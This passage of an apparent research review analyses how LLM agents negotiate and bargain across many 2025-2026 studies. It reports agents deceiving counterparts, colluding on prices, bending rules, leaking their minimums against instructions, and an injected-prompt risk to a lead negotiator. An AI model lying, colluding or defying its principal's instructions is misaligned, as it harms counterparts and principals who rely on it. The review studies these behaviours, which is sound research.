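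Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, put numbers on a similar effect in 9,840 two-party negotiations. A buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They had up to ten rounds to reach a deal. Liang and Xu compared three tiers of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with each model negotiating against a copy of itself:

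| Tier | Reached a deal | Share of possible joint profit | Deals that lost one side money | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

The agreement rate here counts any deal, so it doesn't show the main difference. The baseline models almost always reached a deal, but nearly a fifth of their deals left one side worse off than no deal would have, even though the prompt told both sides to reject such offers.

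The "baseline" group is mixed, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that can reason, captured 98.7% of the possible profit, about as much as the flagships. GPT-4o mini captured 84.6% and Qwen2.5-14B 89.8%. The gap is therefore mostly due to two older models and is weak evidence of differences among strong ones.

The flagships also took longer to agree. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for each extra round, the flagships' advantage disappeared, and they kept 65.3% of the possible profit, against 65.4% for the baseline models. Software exchanges offers in seconds, so this penalty is a stress test rather than an estimate of how much value delay would remove in practice.

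*SocialGym* (2026) gives another reason to expect small differences in capability to have little effect. In its two economic games, one about bargaining and the other about trading cards, GPT-5-mini was clearly the best of ten models. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came second, but the results could not separate any of the other nine models from each other. Those nine were all within 64 Elo points, a gap that gives the stronger player about a 59% chance of winning.

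In a negotiation with more than two parties, one weak agent can make a deal less likely for everyone. In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues mixed GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in their six-party game. When all six agents used GPT-4, 81% of games ended in a feasible deal. When only Eventix, the company leading the project, used GPT-3.5, the rate fell to 50%. It was 62% when GPT-3.5 played the parties that stood to benefit from the project, and 20% when it played everyone.

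Greed didn't cause these failures. When GPT-3.5 played Eventix, it often proposed final deals below its own threshold, and such a deal fails even if it suits all the other parties. In the other roles, it could propose deals that were bad for itself and that the GPT-4 agents then adopted, perhaps because they treated its proposals as being in its interest. Both models are now obsolete, but Liang and Xu's baseline models accepted loss-making contracts, apparently because they also failed to check deals against their own minimum.

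### Who gets the larger share?

A more valuable deal can still leave one party worse off. Suppose two equally matched agents would produce a surplus of 80 points and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, raises the surplus to 100 and takes 65, the other agent gets 35 instead of 40. Zhang and colleagues found that greater capability increased both the total surplus and the amount stronger agents took from weaker ones. In their results, play turns from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models.

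Whether an agent is exploitative depends on what counts as fair. A Princeton senior thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation by how much more an agent gets than a fair baseline would give it. For the item and treaty games, the baseline is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, under which people pay according to how much they value the project.

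The earlier example of the developer, funder and residents shows how much this choice can matter. If only A and B have to agree, they have three feasible deals. Large/low gives A a gain of 45 and B a gain of 15, for a product of 675. Small/low gives 5 × 45 = 225, and large/high gives 15 × 5 = 75. The Nash solution is therefore large/low, in which A gains three times as much as B and the residents get 10 points. An index built on this baseline would not count A's agent as exploiting B, and it would leave out the residents because their consent isn't needed.

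The type of negotiation matters too, but the two accounts differ on how. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other games when agents differed in capability. The thesis finds the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and in "diplomatic accords", which appear to be the same treaty game. In the budgeting game, the main difficulty was coordinating when money was scarce. In the thesis's preliminary results for more than two parties, stronger agents could keep their advantage and sometimes increase it, partly through coalitions. If these results are confirmed, two-party tests may understate how much a weak agent loses in a larger negotiation.

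The split depends on more than capability. When GPT-5.2 sold to another copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. When the weaker GPT-5-mini was the buyer, it got 35.2%. Liang and Xu found a larger effect, about 17 percentage points, when they reversed which of the two models was selling. A model can also be good at finding valuable deals but poor at getting a good price. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, captured nearly all the available profit when it played itself, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping 27% of the surplus.

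The prompt mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how much delay should matter to it and to the other side. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. A principal can change these settings for free, without paying for a better model.

People have also lost out to stronger agents outside simulations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded people's real belongings, and participants represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the agents were bargaining for the people they represented, this counts as loyalty to a principal rather than greed, as this report uses those terms.

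### Does more reasoning remove bargaining biases?

Zhang and colleagues also let models do more reasoning before they replied, but this did not reliably improve the models' results. According to a fuller version of the abstract for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, more capable models also did not consistently do better when competition was intense.

One possible reason is that the models already have an accurate enough picture of the other side but fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents their opponents' preferences. The agents represented these accurately early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They tended to make concessions the other side would value without asking for enough in return. Requiring them to pair each concession with an explicit request made individual offers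 look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger models would converge on the same rational way of bargaining. Their six models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. In one game, a seller whose item cost 40 bargained with a buyer who valued it at 60. Claude was a strong seller and a weak buyer, GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently here, so benchmark scores are a poor way to choose a negotiator.

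Ríos and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to let the first number mentioned pull the final price towards it. They had Claude and Gemini each play 100 games against themselves, with seller costs between 20 and 40 and buyer values between 60 and 80. They expressed the opening offer and the final price as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's value:

(price − cost) / (value − cost)

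The two positions were strongly correlated, at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The paper concludes that better reasoning hasn't removed the bias.

This measure can produce a strong correlation without any anchoring. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 48. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the positions are 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.20. The correlation is almost perfect even though neither price changes, because both positions depend on the same cost and value. The models opened at 50 very often, whatever the item had cost them, so this problem applies here. To measure anchoring properly, researchers would have to vary the opening offer while keeping the cost and value fixed.

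Even without the correlation, the habit of opening at 50 is a weakness, because a seller that ignores its own costs when naming a price will sometimes ask for too little. An opponent that knows the habit can also plan for it.

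## Are models sometimes too generous instead?

In several settings, researchers have found that models concede too much rather than hold out too long. This happened even in some settings where the prompt told the model to make as much money as it could.

### The same total with a smaller share for the proposer

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. On its turn, a player proposes a swap, such as six red chips for eight green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. Each player makes three proposals and earns the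 increase in the total value of its chips.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours for real money. They gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values, proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, and rules out values that don't fit what the others accept or reject. Each game had only one kind of player, so GPT-4o, for example, traded only with copies of itself.

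These are the results with three colours. The first column compares the group's surplus with the highest total possible without leaving any player worse off. The other two columns cover only accepted proposals.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
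| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o did as well as the people in total, but when another player accepted its offer, it gained only about a third as much as a person did. The Bayesian agents asked for far more and were often refused, yet they captured the most surplus in every version of the game (73–80%). This was easier because their partners accepted any offer that left them better off, which people don't always do.

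An agent can concede much of the gain from a trade without changing the total surplus. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to A and $0.90 to B, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If A gives ten blue chips for five green ones, A gains $0.50 and B gains $6.50. If A asks for ten green chips instead, A gains $3 and B gains $4. The surplus is $7 either way. In a group of identical agents, each also recovers some of what it concedes when the others make generous proposals. A principal whose agent faced a harder bargainer would have no such compensation, but Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

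The prompt told the models to make as much money as possible and to propose only profitable trades. A second version had the model draft several proposals and choose among them, which barely changed GPT-4o's result (64%).

The problem seems to have been partly a lack of skill. If a trader accepts smaller gains to make its offers more attractive, its rejected offers should be the ones that would have earned it more. That was true of the people, whose rejected offers would have earned them $1.83 on average. GPT-4o's rejected offers would have earned it only $0.35, less than its accepted ones. The models also committed chips early and then couldn't take better trades that came up later.

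Both models date from May 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best models. Qian and colleagues also tested the newer but smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90% of these models' offers traded one chip for one other chip, and the models rarely risked a loss or tried for a large gain, which is cautious but not especially generous.

### Promising help to a rival

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, used newer models in a game that only one player can win. Four players fight over a map of 12 territories, ten of them grouped into four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two particular regions at opposite corners. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack. It can also open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but the game doesn't enforce agreements.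 Finally, it can place up to two support troops on a rival's territory. These troops can't go on the player's own land, so it loses nothing directly by giving them away, but doing so strengthens someone who may win.

Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with only AI players. The results for their "reference agents" are averaged over six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it was the strongest.

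| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Support promises made per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Support promises received per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

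The paper gives the human players' deal rate as 83.5% in one passage but 73.5% in the introduction and the full results table, so 83.5% is probably a typo. A "deal" here is any agreement, whether or not it was good for the player.

People received more than five promises of support for each one they made, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost two for each one it received. The agents were generous but not always honest. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the negotiations together with the agents' private reasoning, and it found lies, misleading statements or intentions hidden in bad faith in a fifth of the reference agents' negotiations and nearly a third of Gemini's. People left no private reasoning to check. The abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but the difference in kept agreements was statistically significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

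Gemini's results also cast some doubt on the idea that generosity loses games. It promised the most support, accepted the most offers without changes, and won about as often as the human players. It may have won through better play on the map, or its promises may have helped it form useful alliances.

A better test is to change how the same agents bargain. O'Neill and colleagues did this on 162 starting positions, where the unmodified reference agents won 22.2% of games. When one added instruction told an agent to "propose deals that favor your position, even if acceptance is uncertain", its win rate rose to 30.9%, or 50 wins instead of 36. It accepted fewer offers without a counteroffer (51.5%, down from 68.5%), but about 95% of its negotiations still ended in a deal. Evidently, the other players would have accepted deals that favored the unmodified agents more, but those agents hadn't proposed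 them.

Two other instructions also raised the agent's win rate, to 30.9% when it was told to seek support troops and to 32.7% when it was told to deceive if necessary. The agent told to deceive misled its counterparts in 83% of negotiations and kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%. Even telling the agent to ask for more raised the share of negotiations involving deception from 21.1% to 30.3%, so a principal who asks for tougher bargaining may also get more deception.

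These gains came at the expense of opponents without this instruction. Since each game has at most one winner, giving all four players the same instruction can't raise everyone's chances.

### Cooperation that ends with the game

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report cooperation based on fairness. Their agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, played two games over repeated rounds. In one, they bid for shares of a resource. In the other, known as a Cournot game, each player chooses a quantity and the price depends on the total. In the two-player version, player i earns

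π_i = x_i(15 − x_i − x_j)

If both players choose 5, each earns 25 and neither can do better by changing alone. Each earns 28.1 if both choose 3.75, but one player can then earn 31.6 by choosing 5.625 instead, which leaves the other with 21.1.

The agents each began with a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent increase its quantity to 5.625, the agent retaliated by raising its own to 5. When they made the opponent cut back sharply, the agent returned to 3.75.

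Yao and colleagues describe this with a formula in which an agent values its own payoff, plus θ times its estimate of the other's payoff, minus a penalty for choosing different quantities. Leaving out the penalty, the best choice satisfies

15 − 2x_i − x_j − θx_j = 0

An agent that chooses 4 when the other chooses 5 therefore has a θ of 0.4. If both choose 3.75, each has a θ of 1, as if it gave the other's payoff the same weight as its own.

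However, θ is calculated from the quantities, so it can't show why an agent chose them. A selfish player would also cooperate here if it expected retaliation. Overproducing gains it 3.5 points once, but if play then returns to the starting quantities, it loses 3.1 points in every later round and is worse off after two. The end of the game supports this reading, because the agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and played its most profitable response in the last round, when it could no longer face retaliation. Its written reasoning did mention fairness, but since it stopped cooperating in the last round, it is hard to tell whether fairness or strategy motivated its earlier cooperation.

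The prompts also affected how the agents played. When told to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their moves slowly and reached different outcomes depending on where they started. For the resource game, the cooperative prompt included an explanation that everyone gains if all players lower their bids, and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Bids then fell from 0.5 towards 0.1, which would raise each player's profit from 0.5 to 0.9. The experiment shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan when researchers supply it.

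The players switched abruptly from cooperating to playing selfishly when some valued the good much more than others did. They also behaved erratically in larger groups where they could see only the total of everyone's choices, although that total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

### Does training as a helpful assistant explain it?

Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests this training may cause early concessions, since an agent trained to agree with whoever it is talking to may also accept their terms. Qian and colleagues suggest a similar cause, along with excessive caution and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but say the causes remain unclear.

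The idea fits what happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude models ran a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic had told the first version to generate profits, yet employees talked it into selling items at a substantial loss. After a second phase with newer models, Anthropic suspected that training to be helpful had made the agents decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Adding an AI manager cut discounts by about 80%, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Better prompts and mandatory price checks helped more, as did staff growing tired of asking, so it is hard to say how much any one change achieved.

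*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how training affects cooperation and found evidence that it makes models less cooperative rather than more. It compared three stages of seven small open models: the base model before any assistant training, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, both trained versions cooperated less than the base models in all six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative move. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time, and the trained versions about 14% and 10%. In a seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, the trained versions cooperated more than the base models by naming higher numbers.

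This weakens the simple claim that assistant training makes models generous, but doesn't refute it. The base models' 54% barely changed with the payoffs, and a player choosing at random would score about the same. The prompt also included an instruction to maximize long-run payoff, and trained models follow instructions better. A model could also learn to defect in abstract games and still give in to a customer who pleads for a discount.

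Some apparent kindness may be a response to wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models cooperated every time when they answered without reasoning and the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". They no longer cooperated every time when the moves had neutral names.

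Poor bargaining can also look like generosity. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models with people in two-party price negotiations. People settled around $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini drifted towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they were on. Selling at that price looks far too generous, while buying at it looks very tough. Some model sellers had revealed their minimum early, against instructions, which is a costly mistake whether or not the model is trying to be kind.

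### Instructions, repetition and payoffs

A profit goal alone doesn't determine whether a model plays generously. GPT-4o in the chip game and Claude in the shop both gave too much away despite having one. Advice on how to bargain made more difference, as with the instruction to ask for more in the conquest game. The agents in that game may have been willing to deal partly because the standard prompt suggested that they "form alliances" and "propose mutually beneficial deals". The human players got the rules but no tactical advice.

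It may also matter who is on the other side, since models might give way to a person who asks for a favour but not to a business rival. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. They began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude won a similar contest by bending rules, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the instruction was to maximise the final bank balance. However, the models and the settings both differed from those in the office shop, so testing this would require putting one model in the same shop with each kind of counterpart.

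The last rounds of the Cournot game suggest that repeated play explains some cooperation, but its effect varies by game. Liu and colleagues gave models the same past records and told them either that this was the final round or that another would almost certainly follow. The prospect of another round raised restraint by 15 percentage points in a shared-resource game but made almost no difference in a public goods game. Showing the fully trained models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered their cooperation by 11 points on average, compared with one point for the base models.

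A game's payoffs don't reliably predict whether models will play generously or selfishly. Agents in the conquest game agreed to almost everything, even though only one player could win. The problem was the terms they agreed to, not agreement itself, since agents that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of games.

Whether models play selfishly may depend more on how easy the selfish move is to find. Recent models told to maximise their own points nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas, where finding that move takes a line of algebra. A player opening the three-colour chip game has about 120 swaps that would benefit it and might benefit someone else. The prompt gave a player responding to an offer the exact amount it would gain, but a proposer had to find a good trade itself, and GPT-4o gave so much away when proposing. In the conquest game, the harm from strengthening a rival may not appear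 until several turns later.

On this account, models concede because they can't work out what to ask for. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that opening offers shape final deals more than the parties' priorities do. If the account is right, stronger models should concede less. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent in the conquest game, promised more support than the average agent, so either the account is incomplete or those promises were worth making.

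## In what ways is their play inconsistent?

An agent that can't work out what to ask for may also fail to notice when a deal is bad for it, and so act against its own scores. Agents can also contradict the facts, their promises, their opinions of other parties, or their play in similar games.

Such contradictions have at least four possible causes. The agent may have made an error, such as adding up its points wrongly. It may be bluffing to get a better deal. Its choices may vary at random. Or the agent may be reacting to wording that doesn't affect the payoffs.

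Counting contradictions doesn't reveal their cause. To find it, researchers have to vary the conditions and see whether the count changes. Rerunning an identical game shows how much play varies at random, and rewording the prompt while keeping the scores the same shows how sensitive play is to wording. Penalizing false statements should reduce bluffs but not errors.

### Accepting deals that are worse than no deal

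Sarker and colleagues recorded how often agents accepted deals below their own thresholds in baseline games without trust scores. Each model played each of 20 games ten times, filling all five roles. One party secretly wanted no deal, but every game had at least eight possible deals that met the thresholds of the other four.

The paper gives these "invalid" agreements as percentages without saying what they are percentages of. They can't be percentages of all 200 games, because 67.8% of 200 is 135.6, which isn't a whole number. They do fit as percentages of all agreements, since 135 out of 199, for example, is 67.8%. The counts in this table assume that reading.

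| Model | Games with a deal, out of 200 | Deals accepted below threshold | Remaining deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 199 | 135 (67.8%) | 64 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 191 | 28 (14.7%) | 163 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 133 | 61 (45.9%) | 72 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 189 | 1 (0.5%) | 188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 94 | 0 | 94 |

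GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached the most deals, but it had the fewest left after excluding those that at least one party should have refused based on its own scores. Its honest parties gained an average of 4.8 points over having no deal, compared with about 16 with reasoning. Grok reached far fewer deals with reasoning than without, but it reached more that no party should have refused.

Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, because the first proposal to win enough votes is final, and a party that votes for a bad deal may be stuck with it. Error is more plausible, because a voter has to look up five numbers, add them and compare the total with its threshold. In one game, SkyDrop Logistics has a threshold of 62. If it gets its second choice on its two most important issues and its favourite options on the rest, the deal is worth 27 + 11 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 68. If the option worth 11 is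 replaced with one worth 2, the total drops to 59, below the threshold. The big improvement with reasoning also suggests error.

The prompt's wording may have contributed, since it told two of the four honest parties that they were "willing to spend some of your own points" to get a deal through. A model could take that as permission to go below its threshold, although the same passage describes a good outcome as one that clears the threshold. The percentages combine these parties with the two hard bargainers, so they don't show how much the wording mattered.

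Earlier research on two-party negotiation found related faults. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reported unstable goals and agents that accepted dominated offers, meaning offers worse than another available option.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues counted bad proposals rather than bad votes. In the standard six-party game, 11.2% of proposals by Mistral-Small agents fell below the proposer's own threshold, compared with 0.6% for GPT-4o. Agents can respect their own thresholds and still fail to find a deal: Phi-4 agents proposed deals below theirs less than 1% of the time, yet only 25% of their games ended in a feasible deal, compared with 80% for Mistral-Small.

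### Wrong sums and acceptable deals

*PieArena* measures arithmetic separately from decisions. After each game with more than one issue, both agents report what the deal is worth to them, and a program checks their answers. GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-5 99.6% of the time. Grok-3 was right 15.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0% and GPT-4.1 5.4%. *PieArena* covers only two-party negotiation, so these results can't show how models cope with several parties at once.

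Even so, GPT-4.1 did at least as well as its BATNA in 96.8% of those deals. Only an exact answer counts as correct, and a wrong total does no harm if the deal is well above the minimum. In *PieArena*, accuracy was also not measurably related to how much of the surplus an agent won. The games of Sarker and colleagues leave less room for mistakes, because fewer than 1% of the possible deals meet every honest party's threshold.

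The 13 models in *PieArena* respected their BATNAs in 95–100% of deals across all scenarios, partly because of how they were selected. Of the 326 models initially considered, 232 ran reliably. Each of these had six attempts at a negotiation with no acceptable deal, and 83 at least once failed to walk away. Only 20 of the remaining 149 got through six runs of a job negotiation in which both sides had to agree on identical terms, obey the rules and beat their BATNAs. The final 13 came from these 20 and some newer models. A principal who picks a model without such screening shouldn't expect the same compliance.

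### Bluffs and other false statements

*PieArena* measures lying by having GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and count invented facts, misstated limits and false claims about the rules. The lie rate is the number of lies per message, so a rate of 46.8% means about 47 lies in every 100 messages, not that the agent lied in 46.8% of its negotiations.

The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4% in two multi-issue scenarios to 46.8% in a scenario where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. The paper suggests that people haggling over a price rely mostly on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and rival quotes. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 47.9% to 24.0%. There was only one price scenario, so something else about it could explain the differences.

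The judge is given each side's real limits, so it can catch bluffs. It is also instructed not to count wrong sums as lies. But it can't tell a deliberate bluff from an accidental misstatement of a limit, since both produce the same false sentence. Its counts are also approximate. Two people independently scored 96 transcripts. Their lie counts correlated at 0.64 with each other, and the judge's counts correlated at 0.755 with their average.

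Agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly better results. In multi-issue deals, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, though the lies may not have caused the gain.

One way to identify bluffs is to penalize them. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. If both claim 50, they get 50 tokens each. If one claims 150 instead, it gets 75. The researchers counted overstatements of more than 10% and varied the penalty for lying from zero to an amount that made it a sure loss.

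On average, varying the penalty had more than twice as much effect as varying the instructions from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The five reasoning models overstated less often as the penalty rose, as expected if they were bluffing. Llama, the only model without reasoning, barely changed how often it overstated. Its false claims may have been errors, or it may have failed to take the penalty into account. A judge that only read the messages could not have detected this difference.

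### Promises and contributions

Agents in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game broke about three in ten of their agreements, but the game has only one winner, which gives players strong reasons to break them.

Zaman and colleagues also tested a six-player public goods game, in which everyone can gain by cooperating. In each of eight rounds, every player gets 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put in a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 and divides it equally, so each player gains by free-riding. Players can send private messages, publicly accuse free-riders and pledge an amount in advance. One player is the model being tested, and the other five are always the same cheaper models.

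The main measure is the exploitation rate:

1 − (average contribution / 20)

An agent that contributes 5 tokens has an exploitation rate of 0.75 whether it pledged 20 tokens or 5. The rate therefore measures free-riding, not broken promises, which can be detected only by comparing each pledge with the contribution that followed it. Even a shortfall could have an innocent explanation, for example if the agent cut its contribution after discovering that others were free-riding.

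The instructions about manipulation affected the exploitation rate about three times as much as the incentives did. These instructions are relevant to how the agent should play, because permission to manipulate changes what its principal is asking for. An agent that free-rides only when its instructions permit manipulation is consistent with those instructions, even if the other players see it as unreliable.

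### Changing standards for other parties

Agents' opinions of other parties can also be unstable, whether or not the agents vote in line with them. In one version of their experiment, Sarker and colleagues let agents choose their own criteria for deciding whom to trust. The weight the agents gave to different kinds of behaviour changed between consecutive games in at least 97% of cases, and about 27–35% of the total weight moved each time.

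The paper interprets this as adaptation to what the agents had just seen. That is reasonable, but some of the movement could be random variation. Having an agent assess the same transcript several times would show how much.

An agent's role also affected its judgement. When agents used their own criteria and had advice on how to use trust, Grok agents playing hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while those playing pragmatic deal-makers gave it 0.31, even though both were the same model assessing the same public record. The hard bargainers often treated constant rejection as a sign of reliability, whereas the deal-makers treated it as unwillingness to cooperate. A fixed set of criteria largely removed this difference, which suggests that it came from how the agents defined trust rather than what they noticed.

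### Success in one game and failure in the next

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested three models on five six-party games. All five games had the same rules and the same number of possible deals, and each was about a construction project. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a feasible deal. Each figure is based on 20 runs.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
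| Base game | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base game, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini on the base game but reached no feasible deals on game 3. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can't support an objective ranking of models. Their conclusion is right for these two models, but some of the reversals are too small to mean much. For instance, Mistral-Small led Qwen2.5-72B by only eight deals to six on game 2, and Qwen2.5-72B came first in the other four games.

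Mistral-Small fell from 16 deals out of 20 on the base game to none on game 3, a drop too large to be due to chance. A shortage of workable deals doesn't explain it either. Both games have 55 feasible deals, and 35 of those in game 3 suit all six parties, compared with 12 in the base game. A simple program that adjusts earlier proposals until they meet its own threshold succeeded in 83% of runs on game 3 and 63% on the base game.

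When Mistral-Small played game 3, the agent leading the project proposed an acceptable deal at some point in half of the attempts, but its final proposal was never acceptable. GPT-4o mini had a milder version of this problem on the base game, where its lead agent proposed an acceptable deal in 90% of games but finished with one in only 55%. The lead agent doesn't know the other parties' scores, so it may abandon an acceptable deal without realising it. These results therefore don't distinguish poor judgement from a lack of information.

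Of these games, only the reworded base game tests wording directly, because it keeps the scores and changes only the descriptions. With the new wording, Mistral-Small's deals fell from 16 to 12, Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 17 to 19, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 11. Differences of this size could be random, so the test doesn't show whether wording has an effect. Games 1 to 3 change both the story and the scores, so they can't show which one caused a model's result to change. The layout of the prompt also affects results.

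Zaman and colleagues found even less stability across tasks that differ more. They ranked six models in each of five tasks, including bargaining, the common-pool game and sales, by how often the models manipulated others when the instructions permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations. Each correlation is unreliable because it is based on only six models, but with an average so close to zero, a principal has little reason to assume that a model that was honest in one task will be honest in another.

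## What happens when one party is greedy or wants no deal?

In the standard six-party game, every agent has instructions to compromise. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran versions with one or two greedy agents, or with a blocking agent that preferred no deal, without telling the other agents.

When all six GPT-4 agents were willing to compromise, 81% of games ended in a feasible deal. The rate fell to 57% when the environmental group was greedy, 65% when two of the parties that stood to benefit from the project were greedy, and 27% when Eventix, the lead party, was greedy. When one agent instead tried to block a deal, the rate was 63% if it chose which party to target and 58% if the researchers chose for it.

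Each figure comes from about 20 games, so the drop from 81% to 57% is about five deals and could be due to chance. The drops with a blocking agent could also be due to chance. Only the drop to 27% is too large for chance to explain.

### How a greedy party can sink a deal

The environmental group scores points on only two of the five issues, location and environmental impact. In one transcript, its greedy agent offered to support the others on the grant, compensation and hiring in return for the strongest environmental measures. The offer was sensible because those three issues don't affect the group's score.

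The trouble started when the other agents conceded too much to one party, which can leave another with no acceptable deal. Eventix needs 55 points but gets none from building onshore or from the strongest environmental measures. If a deal includes both, Eventix must get all 55 from the other three issues, which are worth at most 75. In one game, its agent calculated that the deal the others were converging on was worth only 44, so it asked for the largest possible grant and lower compensation for the neighbouring cities to get back to 55.

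### Why the lead party matters most

Eventix, the lead agent, can ignore greedy demands from the other five agents because it alone writes the final deal. The others can only talk, so they cannot correct a greedy final offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues also warn of a security risk, since an outsider could wreck the talks by slipping a greedy instruction into the lead agent's prompt.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested how much the other agents contribute by removing them. GPT-4o mini, playing the lead party alone, had to guess an acceptable deal from the public description of the project. It succeeded in nine of ten games, and in eight of ten when all six agents talked. Under a more elaborate prompt, it succeeded in only three of ten games alone but seven of ten with the others. So the talks sometimes help,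 but a lead party that barely uses what the others say won't be affected much by their greed or sabotage.

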